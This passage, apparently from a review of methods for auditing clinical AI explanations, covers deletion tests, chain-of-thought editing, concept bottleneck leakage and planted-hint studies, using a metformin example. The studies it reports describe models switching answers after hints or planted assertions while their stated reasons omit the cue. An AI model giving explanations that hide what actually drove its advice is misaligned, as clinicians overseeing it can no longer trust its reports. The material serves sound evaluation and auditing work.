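| What the program does | Delete the eGFR | Change the eGFR to 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Advises stopping if eGFR is below 30 | Advice disappears | Advice disappears |
| Advises stopping unless the record has an eGFR of 30 or more | Advice stays | Advice disappears |
| Advises stopping if the record has any eGFR result | Advice disappears | Advice stays |

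The program that requires an eGFR of 30 or more treats a missing result as a reason for caution, so deleting a value of 24 doesn't change its advice. A tester who only deleted the eGFR would wrongly conclude that the program doesn't use the value. The program that reacts to any result may have learned that doctors order the test for sicker patients. It passes the deletion test, although any other eGFR value would produce the same advice.

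Removing a finding is also different from asserting its opposite. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, point out that deleting "no chest pain" from a record makes the finding unavailable but does not state that the patient has chest pain. The tester therefore rarely knows what the new recommendation should be. Without an eGFR, a careful metformin tool could ask for a new test, advise stopping metformin until the result arrives, or recalculate the eGFR from the creatinine. However, deletion does not require the tester to choose a new clinical value.

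### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Deletion tests are older than today's chatbots. In *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets for testing the explanations of text classifiers, DeYoung and colleagues adapted earlier work into two measures. Both apply to a rationale r, meaning the snippets of an input x that supposedly explain a prediction. If m(x)_j is the probability that the model gives to its original prediction j, then:

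comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x without r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r alone)_j

High comprehensiveness means that the model's confidence in its prediction fell when the rationale was removed, so the rationale mattered. A negative score means that its confidence rose. For sufficiency, a low score is better because the rationale alone supports the prediction almost as well as the whole input does.

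Suppose the metformin tool gives "stop" a probability of 0.95 on the full record, 0.91 without the eGFR, and 0.93 when the eGFR is the only clinical finding left. Comprehensiveness is 0.04 and sufficiency is 0.02. The eGFR alone is enough to support the advice, but removing it barely changes the probability. A program that recommends stopping for either a low eGFR or "CKD stage 4" would behave this way.

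DeYoung and colleagues also deleted words at random for comparison. On movie reviews, they deleted the words that LIME, an explanation method, ranked as most important, in increasing amounts up to half the text. The probability of the original prediction fell by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.058 when they deleted random words. The comparison is needed to estimate how much of the 0.187 drop came from damaging the text, whichever words were removed.

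Both measures need the model's probabilities, which many commercial language models do not provide. Two recent medical studies instead counted how often the answer changed. They deleted cited findings one at a time, whereas *ERASER*'s comprehensiveness measure removes the whole rationale at once. Neither study reports a comparison with random deletions.

### Redacting quotations from exam questions

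Afolabi and colleagues also ran a deletion test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. They gave each model 100 MedQA questions and asked for an answer with up to five reasoning steps. Every step had to include a short, exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with [REDACTED] and asked for a new answer.

The published example is a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, whose white blood cells contain large pockets of microbes. The correct diagnosis is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder. The model's first step quotes "recurrent bacterial infections", and the edited question begins with a boy who needs evaluation for [REDACTED]. But the next sentence still mentions hospital stays "due to his bacterial infections", so the model could still read the finding there.

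Afolabi and colleagues describe this as removing reasoning steps, but they edited the question. The model reasoned afresh from a question with a phrase missing, not from its earlier reasoning with a step missing. The test can therefore show whether the answer needed the quoted phrase, but not whether it depended on the written reasoning. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, also describes the study as redacting reasoning steps, and calls it the closest existing partial solution to testing clinical explanations.

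The study's main measure is causal density, the share of deletions that change the answer. Afolabi and colleagues calculate the share for each question and then average over questions, so that a question with five steps counts no more than one with two:

causal density = (1/N) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t 1[ answer to question i without quotation t ≠ original answer ]

Here N is the number of questions, T_i is the number of steps for question i, and 1[…] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Three other measures take account of whether answers are correct:

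- Damage is the average share of deletions that make the answer wrong, among questions that the model first got right.
- Rescue is the average share of deletions that make the answer right, among questions that the model first got wrong.
- Net flip is damage minus rescue.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
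| Accuracy after deletions | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Causal density (95% interval) | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) | 0.12 (0.08 to 0.17) | 0.11 (0.07 to 0.15) |
| Damage | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Rescue | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Net flip (95% interval) | −0.28 (−0.54 to −0.02) | −0.04 (−0.16 to 0.09) | −0.16 (−0.40 to 0.07) |

About nine in ten deletions left the answer unchanged. Afolabi and colleagues put more weight on the negative net flips, which they take to mean that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them. They think this is probably evidence, but not proof, that the explanations were unfaithful.

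Net flip cannot support that reading because the damage and rescue rates have different denominators. ChatGPT's damage rate is based on the 92 questions it first got right, and its rescue rate on the eight it first got wrong. Per 100 questions, an average deletion changed about 0.05 × 92 = 4.6 answers from right to wrong and about 0.31 × 8 = 2.5 from wrong to right. The corresponding figures are 9.5 and 2.0 for Claude, which first got 14 wrong, and 8.0 and 2.4 for Gemini, which first got 11 wrong. Deletions therefore lowered accuracy for all three models.

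The small number of wrong answers also makes the rescue rates imprecise. Because there are at most five steps, ChatGPT's rescue rate is based on no more than 40 re-runs, and ChatGPT is the only model whose interval for net flip excludes zero.

A deeper problem with treating a rescue as a sign of unfaithfulness is that a faithful explanation can also produce one. Suppose the metformin tool had wrongly advised continuing the drug "because blood sugar is well controlled", and deleting the blood sugar result made it advise stopping. This would count as a rescue and lower net flip, even though the deletion would have shown that the cited finding drove the wrong advice. Causal density better measures whether cited findings matter because it counts changes in either direction.

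A few of the published figures are also inconsistent. Afolabi and colleagues give Claude's loss of accuracy as 0.01 in the text but 0.08 in their table, and the table's figure fits Claude's damage and rescue rates. Subtracting the rescue rate from the damage rate gives −0.26 for ChatGPT and −0.13 for Gemini, which differ from the printed values by more than rounding can explain.

### Removing concepts instead of quotations

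The researchers who wrote *Beyond Accuracy* ran a larger deletion test. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave 150 MedQA questions to six models, which makes 900 pairs of model and question. Each model answered and cited five clinical concepts, such as "cardiac anomalies". The researchers removed each concept's explicit mention from the question, asked again, and calculated a Causal Faithfulness Score (CFS):

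CFS = number of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer ÷ number of cited concepts

The reported average was 0.233, so fewer than one in four cited concepts made a difference. The average was 0.212 when the model's answer was correct (95% interval 0.194 to 0.230) and 0.398 when it was incorrect (0.358 to 0.439).

| Model | CFS, correct answers | CFS, incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.30 | 0.52 |
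| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Bolla and colleagues call this a correctness paradox, which they explain by suggesting that a model can reach a right answer through a learned shortcut and then write a plausible clinical rationale for it. This may happen, but the paradox has a simpler explanation. When a model knows a condition well, the question usually contains several clues to it, so deleting one makes little difference, but when a model rates two options about equally, deleting almost any clue can change its answer. Scores were also higher on the questions that more of the models got wrong, as expected under both explanations.

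A model that answers inconsistently will sometimes change its answer after a deletion even if the deleted concept had no effect. Bolla and colleagues asked each unedited question ten times, and the less consistently a model answered, the higher its CFS tended to be (Spearman correlation −0.466). They conclude that consistent answers can come from stable shortcuts, but the same correlation would appear if part of the CFS were ordinary variation between runs, which a section below covers.

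#### The newborn example

The study's worked example shows how hard it can be to say what a deletion removed. The question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large artery leaving the heart. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o mini chose low parathyroid hormone as the most likely finding because it diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder that can leave the parathyroid glands underdeveloped.

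| Cited concept | Does the case description state it? | Answer after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Yes, as the small jaw and cleft palate | Unchanged |
| Cardiac anomalies | Yes, as the single artery | Changed |
| Maternal substance use | Yes | Unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | No | Changed |
| Hypoparathyroidism | No | Changed |

Bolla and colleagues count three of the five concepts as causal and give the explanation a score of 0.60. They define a deletion as removing a concept's explicit mention from the question, but the question mentions neither DiGeorge syndrome nor hypoparathyroidism, so there was nothing to remove. The model inferred DiGeorge syndrome from the jaw, palate and heart, and hypoparathyroidism nearly restates the chosen answer.

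They do not record what they deleted instead. If they deleted nothing, the model received the same question twice and changed its answer for a reason unrelated to DiGeorge syndrome. If they deleted the findings that point to the syndrome, they repeated the edits to the baby's features and heart in a different combination. If they deleted the option about parathyroid hormone, the model could not have repeated its original answer. Only the heart finding is clearly a stated fact whose removal changed the answer. If the score counted only the three concepts that the case states, it would be one in three.

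Clinical tools often display inferences of this sort. The metformin tool might display "Stop metformin because of the risk of lactic acidosis", a dangerous build-up of acid that metformin can cause when the kidneys fail. No field in the man's record contains that risk. A tester could delete all the findings that support the inference at once (the eGFR, the creatinine and the entry for kidney disease) and record the result as a test of those findings. Deleting data can't show whether the tool's advice depended on the inference itself, which is a question about the tool's written reasoning.

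Afolabi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by requiring exact quotations, but they left other mentions of a finding in place. Removing a concept should in principle remove every mention of it, but someone has to decide which words belong to the concept. An audit can combine the two methods by having the model quote a passage, then having a clinician mark every other passage that gives the same fact.

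#### Types of concept

Bolla and colleagues also sorted the cited concepts by type. Deleting the concept changed the answer for 19.2% of symptoms, 21.2% of pathology concepts, 26.1% of diagnostic concepts, 31.1% of treatments and 31.8% of anatomical concepts. They advise clinicians to be particularly cautious about explanations based on symptoms.

The evidence for that advice is limited. The figures for symptoms and anatomy are based on 156 and 170 concepts, a small share of the 4,500 that six models would cite if each cited five per question. A set of rules sorted the concepts, and Bolla and colleagues warn that it may misclassify complex ones. Exam questions also describe symptoms at the greatest length, so a question that loses one symptom will often still have several others that support the same answer.

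#### Inconsistent figures

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* is a preprint, and some of its numbers don't match. The six models' scores in its main table average 0.25, not 0.233. Combining the scores for the 716 correct and 184 incorrect answers also gives 0.25. The 0.233 might be a share of all concepts rather than an average over questions. Those two figures could differ if the models cited different numbers of concepts, and the prompt asked for "3-5" although the method assumes five. A note calls MedGemma's gap between correct and incorrect answers non-significant, but the table above it gives a p-value of 0.01. DeepSeek-R1's score for the stability of its explanations is 0.66 in one table and 0.59 in another.

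These discrepancies do not affect the broad finding that about three-quarters of the deletions left the answer unchanged, whether the true average share of changed answers is 23% or 25%.

### When the answer survives a deletion

Both teams suspect that the models rationalise after the fact, reaching an answer some other way and then listing findings that would justify it. This would produce low scores, but so would redundant findings. A model that relies on both the eGFR and the creatinine can give the same advice when only one of them is deleted. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their single deletions as giving a lower bound on causal influence.

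A changed answer is also a coarse measure of influence. Liao and colleagues used models that report probabilities, so they could see effects too small to change the diagnosis. For each diagnosis d, they measured the margin by which the model preferred it to its closest competitor when only a subset T of the findings was visible:

v_d(T) = s_T(d) − max s_T(c), over all other candidates c

Here s is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a diagnosis. In one case of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, the record included a family history of the same disease. Deleting that history lowered the margin of the model Qwen2.5-7B by 9.50. In natural logarithms, that is a fall of about 13,000-fold in the ratio between the two probabilities. Yet Qwen still ranked myasthenia gravis first. A test that counts changed answers would have recorded no effect, and an explanation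 citing the family history would have looked like a rationalisation. The same deletion lowered BioMistral-7B's margin by less (6.13) but changed its top diagnosis.

Liao and colleagues also tested findings in combination to measure what single deletions miss. They took eight findings from each of 500 structured cases and scored five small open models on every possible subset. Effects of single findings made up only 18% of the strength of the largest effects they found with combinations of up to three. Medical reviewers judged 11 of the combinations they examined invalid, such as "no recent travel" raising the support for an asthma attack. Scoring findings one at a time uncovered none of the 11, although this comparison favours combinations because the researchers drew the 11 from the combination results. The comparison still shows that a model can misuse evidence in ways that single deletions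 don't reveal.

Larger deletions have clearer effects. *MedClarify* (2026) hid one category of information at a time from Llama-3.3-70B, such as all symptoms or all laboratory results, and the model's diagnostic accuracy fell systematically. The experiment did not test explanations, but a tester could use its design to compare deleting one cited finding with deleting all of them.

### The masking objection

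Replacing words with [REDACTED] creates text unlike most of what the model saw in training, so the model may respond to the oddness of the text as well as to the missing information. Hase, Xie and Bansal argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model has learned to treat as evidence. If the test inputs are unlike anything the model saw in training, the result depends partly on how it happens to handle strange inputs.

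Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual such inputs are for Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They altered 10% to 50% of the words in sentences from movie reviews and counted an altered sentence as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the originals. For a version trained to follow instructions, replacing the words with a mask symbol made 93% to 99% of sentences abnormal, and erasing them made 20% to 81% abnormal. Using a second model to fill the gaps with new words made at most 11% abnormal. For a version trained specifically on the reviews, hardly any sentences were abnormal under any of these methods.

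Commercial chatbots resemble the version that follows instructions, so the objection applies to them. But the edits were much larger than deleting one phrase from a long exam question, the model was tiny by current standards, and an unlikely sentence doesn't necessarily change the answer.

Afolabi and colleagues reply by citing *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024), which tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models. In one condition, the model listed words as important, and software replaced them with [REDACTED]. In the other, the model rewrote the passage and inserted the markers itself. An explanation counted as faithful if the model could no longer classify the redacted passage. The two conditions gave similar results, which were nearly identical for the largest Llama 2 model. Madsen and colleagues reason that text written by the model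 cannot be foreign to it, so the similarity shows that the markers cause no trouble.

That argument is weaker than it looks. Both conditions put [REDACTED] in the passage, so any disturbance from the marker could affect both equally. A model can also write a passage on request that would be unusual as an input to it. Madsen and colleagues found that mentioning redaction in the prompt barely changed accuracy, but they measured this on passages with nothing redacted.

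The reply also comes from a different setting. Madsen and colleagues used movie reviews, reading comprehension and logical entailment, with no medical questions. They told the model that the passage might contain redacted words and let it answer "unknown". The published prompt of Afolabi and colleagues includes no explanation of the marker and requires a letter from A to E. A model that detected the missing phrase would still have to pick a letter, and the most likely choice would often be its original answer.

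*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) removed either the correct option or the clinical context from 100 MedQA questions. Replacement options let a model indicate that no listed answer was correct or that there was too little information, and the prompt drew attention to them. Claude Opus 4.8 chose them in 82 cases when the correct option was removed and in 80 when the context was removed. These deletions removed far more than one quotation, but they show that a current model often declines to guess when it has the option. Forcing a choice may therefore make cited findings look less important than they are.

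Strange text should usually make the model more likely to change its answer. Masking could therefore account for some of the changes that Afolabi and colleagues counted, including some rescues. It does not explain well why nine in ten deletions changed nothing, which redundancy and the forced choice explain better.

To check for masking artefacts, researchers can delete the same finding in more than one way. Liao and colleagues compared dropping findings with replacing them by a "not specified" statement. Using the statement instead reduced the number of suspicious combinations per case from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral, but only from 2.38 to 2.17 for Qwen. How a missing finding is presented can therefore account for most of an apparent effect in one model and very little of it in another.

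For the metformin record, the tester could delete the eGFR line in one copy and replace it with "eGFR: result not yet available" in another, as a real record might. Both copies should also omit the value from the clinic letters and the problem list. The test should allow the tool to reply that the result is needed, and the tester should count that reply as a change. If the tool no longer advises stopping metformin for either copy, the change is unlikely to be due to the edited text looking odd. If the advice changes for only one copy, the test shows how the tool handles a blank or a placeholder, but not yet whether the advice depended on the eGFR.

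## Editing the written reasoning and planting unstated causes

Changing or deleting a laboratory result can show whether a tool's advice depends on that result, but not whether the advice depends on the sentence the tool wrote about the result. To test the sentence, a tester leaves the patient's record unchanged and edits the model's chain of thought. To look for influences that the text leaves out, the tester plants a cue that should sway the answer, confirms that it did, and checks whether the displayed reason mentions it.

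### Editing the text before the answer

A language model writes in small pieces, each based on the question and everything the model has written so far. A tester can therefore stop the model partway, alter its text, and have it continue as if the altered text were its own.

Truncation cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once. If the metformin tool gives the same advice after its first sentence as after all six, the advice did not depend on the other five. Inserting an error, such as "metformin is safe down to an eGFR of 15", shows whether a mistake in the reasoning affects the advice. The most direct edit replaces a stated reason with its opposite, as a contradiction test does in the record.

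In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), researchers at Anthropic led by Tamera Lanham cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them, paraphrased them or replaced them with rows of dots. The models' answers depended on the written reasoning much more on some tasks than on others, and on most tasks larger models depended on it less. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence against the hope that better models will explain themselves more faithfully.

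After truncating the reasoning, the tester should check whether the remaining text already states the recommendation. If the first half includes "so metformin should be stopped", the model only has to repeat it. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical language models, distinguishes the answer a model produces after its reasoning is cut short from a diagnosis already stated in the saved text.

### The metformin reasoning

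Suppose the tool writes "The patient takes metformin. eGFR is 24, below 30. Metformin is contraindicated at this level," and then advises stopping the drug. The tester leaves the eGFR of 24 in the patient's record but changes the tool's second sentence to "eGFR is 86, above 30." The tester then deletes everything after that sentence, so the model can't copy its old conclusion, and lets the model continue.

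| How the model continues | Likely meaning | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Advises continuing metformin because eGFR is 86 | The written reasoning overrode the record, so it can drive the advice | Repeat on other patients' records |
| Advises stopping, with no comment on the 86 | The edited sentence did not determine the advice | Replace the whole chain with dots |
| Points out that the record gives 24, then advises stopping | The model checked its text against the record | Use a record that cannot contradict the text |
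| Advises stopping because creatinine is 2.9 | Another finding was enough to support the advice | Edit the statement about creatinine as well |

In the first result, the tool's written reasoning drives its advice, but one false sentence in that reasoning was enough to make it recommend a contraindicated drug.

A model that corrects the false sentence has done what a careful pharmacist would do, so the tester should count corrections separately from unchanged answers. A correction doesn't show that the text had no influence, because the advice may depend on the corrected sentence. The tester can check this by removing the kidney results, the kidney disease entry and the referral from the record, then running two copies that differ only in whether the reasoning gives an eGFR of 24 or 86. If the advice differs consistently between them, the text caused the difference.

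Barez and colleagues object that the model might never have written the edited chain itself, the same objection others have raised to masked words. For example, a model might never write "eGFR is 86" when the record shows 24. Giving both copies the same stripped record reduces the problem, although a model might still be affected by the lack of a source for either number.

### Medical chains of thought

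In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited the written reasoning of 14 models on four sets of multiple-choice medical questions. They removed the final answer from each chain of reasoning, altered the rest, and had the model continue from there with the original question still included. Their main comparison used five edits: cutting the chain in half, deleting a step, changing a decisive word, inserting a neutral sentence, and swapping two steps.

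The edits produced a median change in accuracy of about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original accuracy. GPT-4o scored 85% with or without the edits, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 82%. Two small models lost 3 to 4 points, which the researchers attribute to very short or badly formed reasoning chains.

Accuracy can miss the effects of edits, since spoiling one right answer and repairing one wrong answer leaves it unchanged. Changes in individual answers are more informative. Qwen2.5-14B changed its answer in at most 1% of cases when the researchers substituted a decisive word. They also cut the reasoning to 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and measured how often a model still gave its original answer after at least one of the three cuts. The rate was 93% for two models trained to reason at length, HuatuoGPT-o1 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. But three-quarters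 of a chain may already contain the conclusion, so this figure exaggerates how early the models settled on an answer.

Changing a decisive word is similar to the metformin edit, but it leaves the rest of the reasoning unchanged. In one of the study's examples, a model explains why acetazolamide prevents mountain sickness and names the drug more than once. If only one mention were changed, the model could easily recover the answer from the others, or work it out again from the question.

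The models may not have needed to reason in writing. Across the nine open models without special reasoning training, asking for a chain of thought lowered accuracy by a median of 0.4 points compared with asking for the answer directly. Many exam questions test recall, and a model that has learned which drug treats mountain sickness has little to work out. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that harder tasks do require written reasoning, because the model has to store intermediate results in its text. A tool that calculates a dose from weight, kidney function and three earlier drug levels might therefore depend on its written reasoning much more than these models did.

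Xu, Gao and colleagues call a chain "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, and "unfaithful" only if it also misdescribes what did. If the metformin tool's sentence about eGFR is decorative, it can still name the right cause.

### Moving the reasoning to another question

A second medical study found that the written reasoning can matter a great deal. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) planted misleading statements in exam questions, then selected 40 reasoning chains in which a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached the planted wrong answer without mentioning the statement.

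They cut each chain every four sentences, pasted the part before the cut onto the same question without the misleading statement, and had the model answer 30 times. The prompt no longer contained the statement, so any extra support for the wrong answer had to come from the pasted text. The typical chain made the wrong answer at least 50% likely after 35% of its length when the statement had been fabricated clinical evidence, and after 72% when it had simply asserted an answer.

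The researchers had no matching chains from unaltered questions, so the late rise for assertions may partly reflect the point at which any chain commits to an answer. They also used only questions on which the statement had raised the chance of the wrong answer by more than 20 percentage points, so the result applies only to cases where the model had already gone wrong.

The two studies are compatible. Xu, Gao and colleagues left the evidence for the original answer in the question, so a model with a damaged chain could recover. Linzmayer and Elhadad removed the source of the wrong answer and left only the text. In the metformin case, the chain might have little influence when the record clearly supports stopping the drug, but much more when the record is ambiguous. An audit that edits chains only in clear cases would miss this larger influence.

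A hospital may also be unable to run these tests alone. The tester needs to read the model's full reasoning and supply an altered version, and Linzmayer and Elhadad note that the companies behind the leading models withhold the full reasoning. The vendor would have to run the tests or provide access.

### Reasons written after the answer

None of these edits can test a reason that the model wrote after its recommendation, because changing later text cannot alter the recommendation. Such a reason can still be accurate, but the tester has to check it by changing the patient's data.

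A program might display the reason above the recommendation even though it generated the recommendation first. To check the order, a tester should ask the vendor for the raw output or for the template that sets which field the model fills in first. Some models also generate hidden reasoning before any text the user sees, so the decision may come before the visible reason even when that reason was written before the visible recommendation.

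### Forcing the recommendation through named concepts

Some systems build the connection between reason and recommendation into their design. A concept bottleneck model has two stages. The first turns the input x into scores for named concepts, and the second calculates the output from those scores alone:

ĉ = g(x), then y = f(ĉ)

A metformin version might score "severe kidney impairment" and "takes metformin", then base its advice on those two numbers. If a tester sets the kidney score to zero, the second stage cannot go back to the record and correct the score. A language model that fills in a checklist before answering could do so, because it can still read the record when it decides.

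Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their models identified clinical concepts such as bone spurs in knee X-rays, then used them to grade arthritis about as accurately as an ordinary neural network. When the researchers corrected the model's mistakes about the concepts, its grades became more accurate, as expected if the grades depend on the concepts.

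The design's weakness is leakage, where a concept score carries information that its name does not suggest. Suppose the first stage gives "severe kidney impairment" a score of 0.98 for patients with a nephrology referral and 0.91 for equally ill patients without one. If the second stage advises stopping metformin only above 0.95, the referral determines the advice, but the screen shows "severe kidney impairment" as the reason. The model would still pass the obvious test of setting the kidney score to zero, because the advice would disappear.

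Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), showed that models can encode extra information in this way and that the natural remedies do not fully prevent it. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would expose the leak in the metformin example, since both groups of patients would get the same advice. But a model with many concepts can also encode information in a combination of yes-or-no values. The bottleneck guarantees that the recommendation depends on the scores, but the scores may not mean what their labels suggest. A tester should therefore also edit the referral in the record and check whether the kidney score changes.

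### Planting a cue

To look for an influence that the written reasoning never mentions, a tester adds a cue that favours an answer other than the model's original one. The tester keeps the cases in which the model switches to the favoured answer, then reads the model's stated reasons.

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reason mentions the cue ÷ all switched answers

For the metformin patient, the tester could add "Consultant's opinion: continue metformin" to the record. If the tool then switches to advising continuing the drug "because diabetes control is good", its stated reason omits the consultant's opinion. Deferring to a consultant may be sensible, but a pharmacist reading the screen would need to know that the tool had done so. If the advice stays the same, the added opinion had no effect and the reason need not mention it.

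Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their cues was a set of worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations rarely mentioned the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues ran similar tests on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

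#### Hints and answer positions in medical questions

Afolabi and colleagues tested both kinds of cue on the 100 exam questions they had used for their deletions. In the hint test, they added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." All three models scored 99% or 100% when the hint was right, and they usually followed the hint when it was wrong.

| Response to a wrong hint | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
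|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the hinted option | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 65 | 69 | 74 |
| Explanation mentioned the hint | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of all its explanations, including those for the 20 cases in which it did not follow the hint. If it mentioned the hint in all 20 of those, it acknowledged the hint in only 31 of the 80 cases where it did follow it (39%). That rises to 51 of 80 (64%) if it mentioned the hint in none of the 20. The true figure can't be determined from the published totals. Although Claude mentioned hints more often than ChatGPT did, it also followed bad ones slightly more often.

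Afolabi and colleagues concede that models trained to follow instructions can be expected to follow an explicit hint. A line that begins "Hint:" also looks more like guidance from an examiner than like anything in a patient's notes. It is harder to excuse that the explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. The researchers searched the explanations using word patterns, which could miss a subtle mention, but their manual checks agreed with the search results.

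Their position test gave the opposite result. Each model was given three worked examples with the correct answer at B, then a question whose correct answer was elsewhere. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Accuracy rose by 1 to 10 percentage points, and no explanation mentioned the position of the answers. This omission isn't evidence of unfaithfulness, because the cue hardly changed any answers. The researchers suggest that newer models may be less prone to this bias, or that the exam questions were too easy to provoke it.

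#### Seven kinds of hint

*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of cues, adding seven kinds of hint to 1,804 medical questions. These included a user's suggestion, a highlighted option, a supposed guideline and a reminder of the model's previous response. Each hint had two versions that favoured different options. Seven models produced about 189,000 responses, and another model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether the written reasoning in each response acknowledged the hint.

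QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason, had the best faithfulness scores, at up to 84%, while GPT-4o scored between 20% and 30%. The researchers left OpenAI's o4-mini-high out of these results because it often declined to show its reasoning. GPT-4o and o4-mini-high resisted misleading hints better than the open models, by about 10 percentage points. A tool that resists misleading hints can therefore still give its users little indication of when one has changed its answer.

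The published formula makes the faithfulness scores hard to interpret. It gives the share of all answers that switched to the hint and acknowledged it in the explanation, without dividing by the number that switched. If 5 answers in 100 switch and all 5 explanations acknowledge the hint, the formula gives 0.05 rather than 1.

This affects one of the study's main findings. Reminders of a previous response rarely changed the models' answers, but they lowered average faithfulness to below 10%. Ji and colleagues conclude that such reminders badly damage the transparency of the reasoning. Under the printed formula, however, a hint that rarely changes answers gets a low score no matter how open the explanations are. QwQ-32B's high scores suggest that the researchers may have divided by the number of switched answers instead, since a score of 84% would otherwise require the model to follow at least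 84% of the hints it was scored on. The paper does not resolve the discrepancy.

#### Private reasoning and visible responses

A cue may appear in a reasoning model's private chain of thought but not in the response that a clinician reads. Linzmayer and Elhadad compared the chain of thought with the response after planting either fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option or a bare assertion that this option was correct. The table gives the share of answers that adopted the planted option across 8,627 questions, and the share of visible responses that omitted the cue in a subset of 1,153.

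| Model | Cue | Adopted the planted option | Response omitted the cue | Of those responses, adopted the planted option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | Evidence | 63% | 10% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B version) | Assertion | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Evidence | 43% | 54% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Assertion | 62% | 93% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Evidence | 21% | 52% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Assertion | 49% | 87% | 61% |

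The private reasoning omitted the cue in only 2% to 19% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini might therefore have considered Afolabi and colleagues' hints in reasoning that nobody outside the companies could read, which would be little help to a clinician who sees only the response.

The last column shows that when a response did not mention the fabricated evidence, that evidence had usually not affected the model's answer, but when a response did not mention the assertion, the answer had usually followed it. For a metformin tool, this suggests that a false laboratory result would probably appear in the displayed reason if the tool relied on it, while a colleague's stated opinion could change the advice without being mentioned.

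The effect of a planted assertion also depends on its stated source. GPT-5.4 chose the planted answer 71 percentage points more often when the assertion was attributed to an authority, 53 points more often when it was unattributed, and 4 points more often when it was attributed to the patient. A tester who planted only a patient's opinion might wrongly conclude that such assertions don't affect the tool.

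### Deciding whether a reason mentions the cue

Someone still has to decide what counts as a mention. Suppose the tool writes, "The consultant recommends continuing metformin. Diabetes control is good, so I advise continuing." The text mentions the consultant but presents diabetes control as the reason. Whether this counts as an acknowledgement depends on how strict the judge is.

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning chains from 12 open models. Each chain came from a case where the model had switched to a hinted answer on a general-knowledge or science question. A set of word patterns found acknowledgements of the hint in 74.4% of the chains. The same patterns followed by a panel of three language models gave 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave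 69.7%.

The gap was largest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, such as a professor's suggestion. For these hints, the patterns with the panel found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. Only the panel method found one in 883 cases, and only Sonnet did in two. The models nearly always referred to the opinion, but the classifiers differed on whether a reference was enough to count as an acknowledgement.

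Young also found that the choice of classifier could change which model ranked highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 by the panel method and seventh by Sonnet. *Lie to Me* (2026), the companion study that supplied the data, describes the rankings as stable across the same two methods. The rank correlation was 0.67, so the two rankings were broadly similar but differed too much to be a basis for choosing between two products.

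Published acknowledgement rates for DeepSeek-R1 vary widely. Chen and colleagues found 39%, Chua and Evans found 59% (as reported by Barez and colleagues), and Young's two main methods gave 74.8% and 94.8%. The studies also used different questions, hints and model versions, so differences between classifiers do not explain the whole range. A vendor's acknowledgement rate means little without the judging instructions and some examples of borderline cases. For the metformin tool, the stricter standard is the useful one, because a clinician needs to know whether the consultant's opinion changed the advice, not just that it was in the record.

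### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

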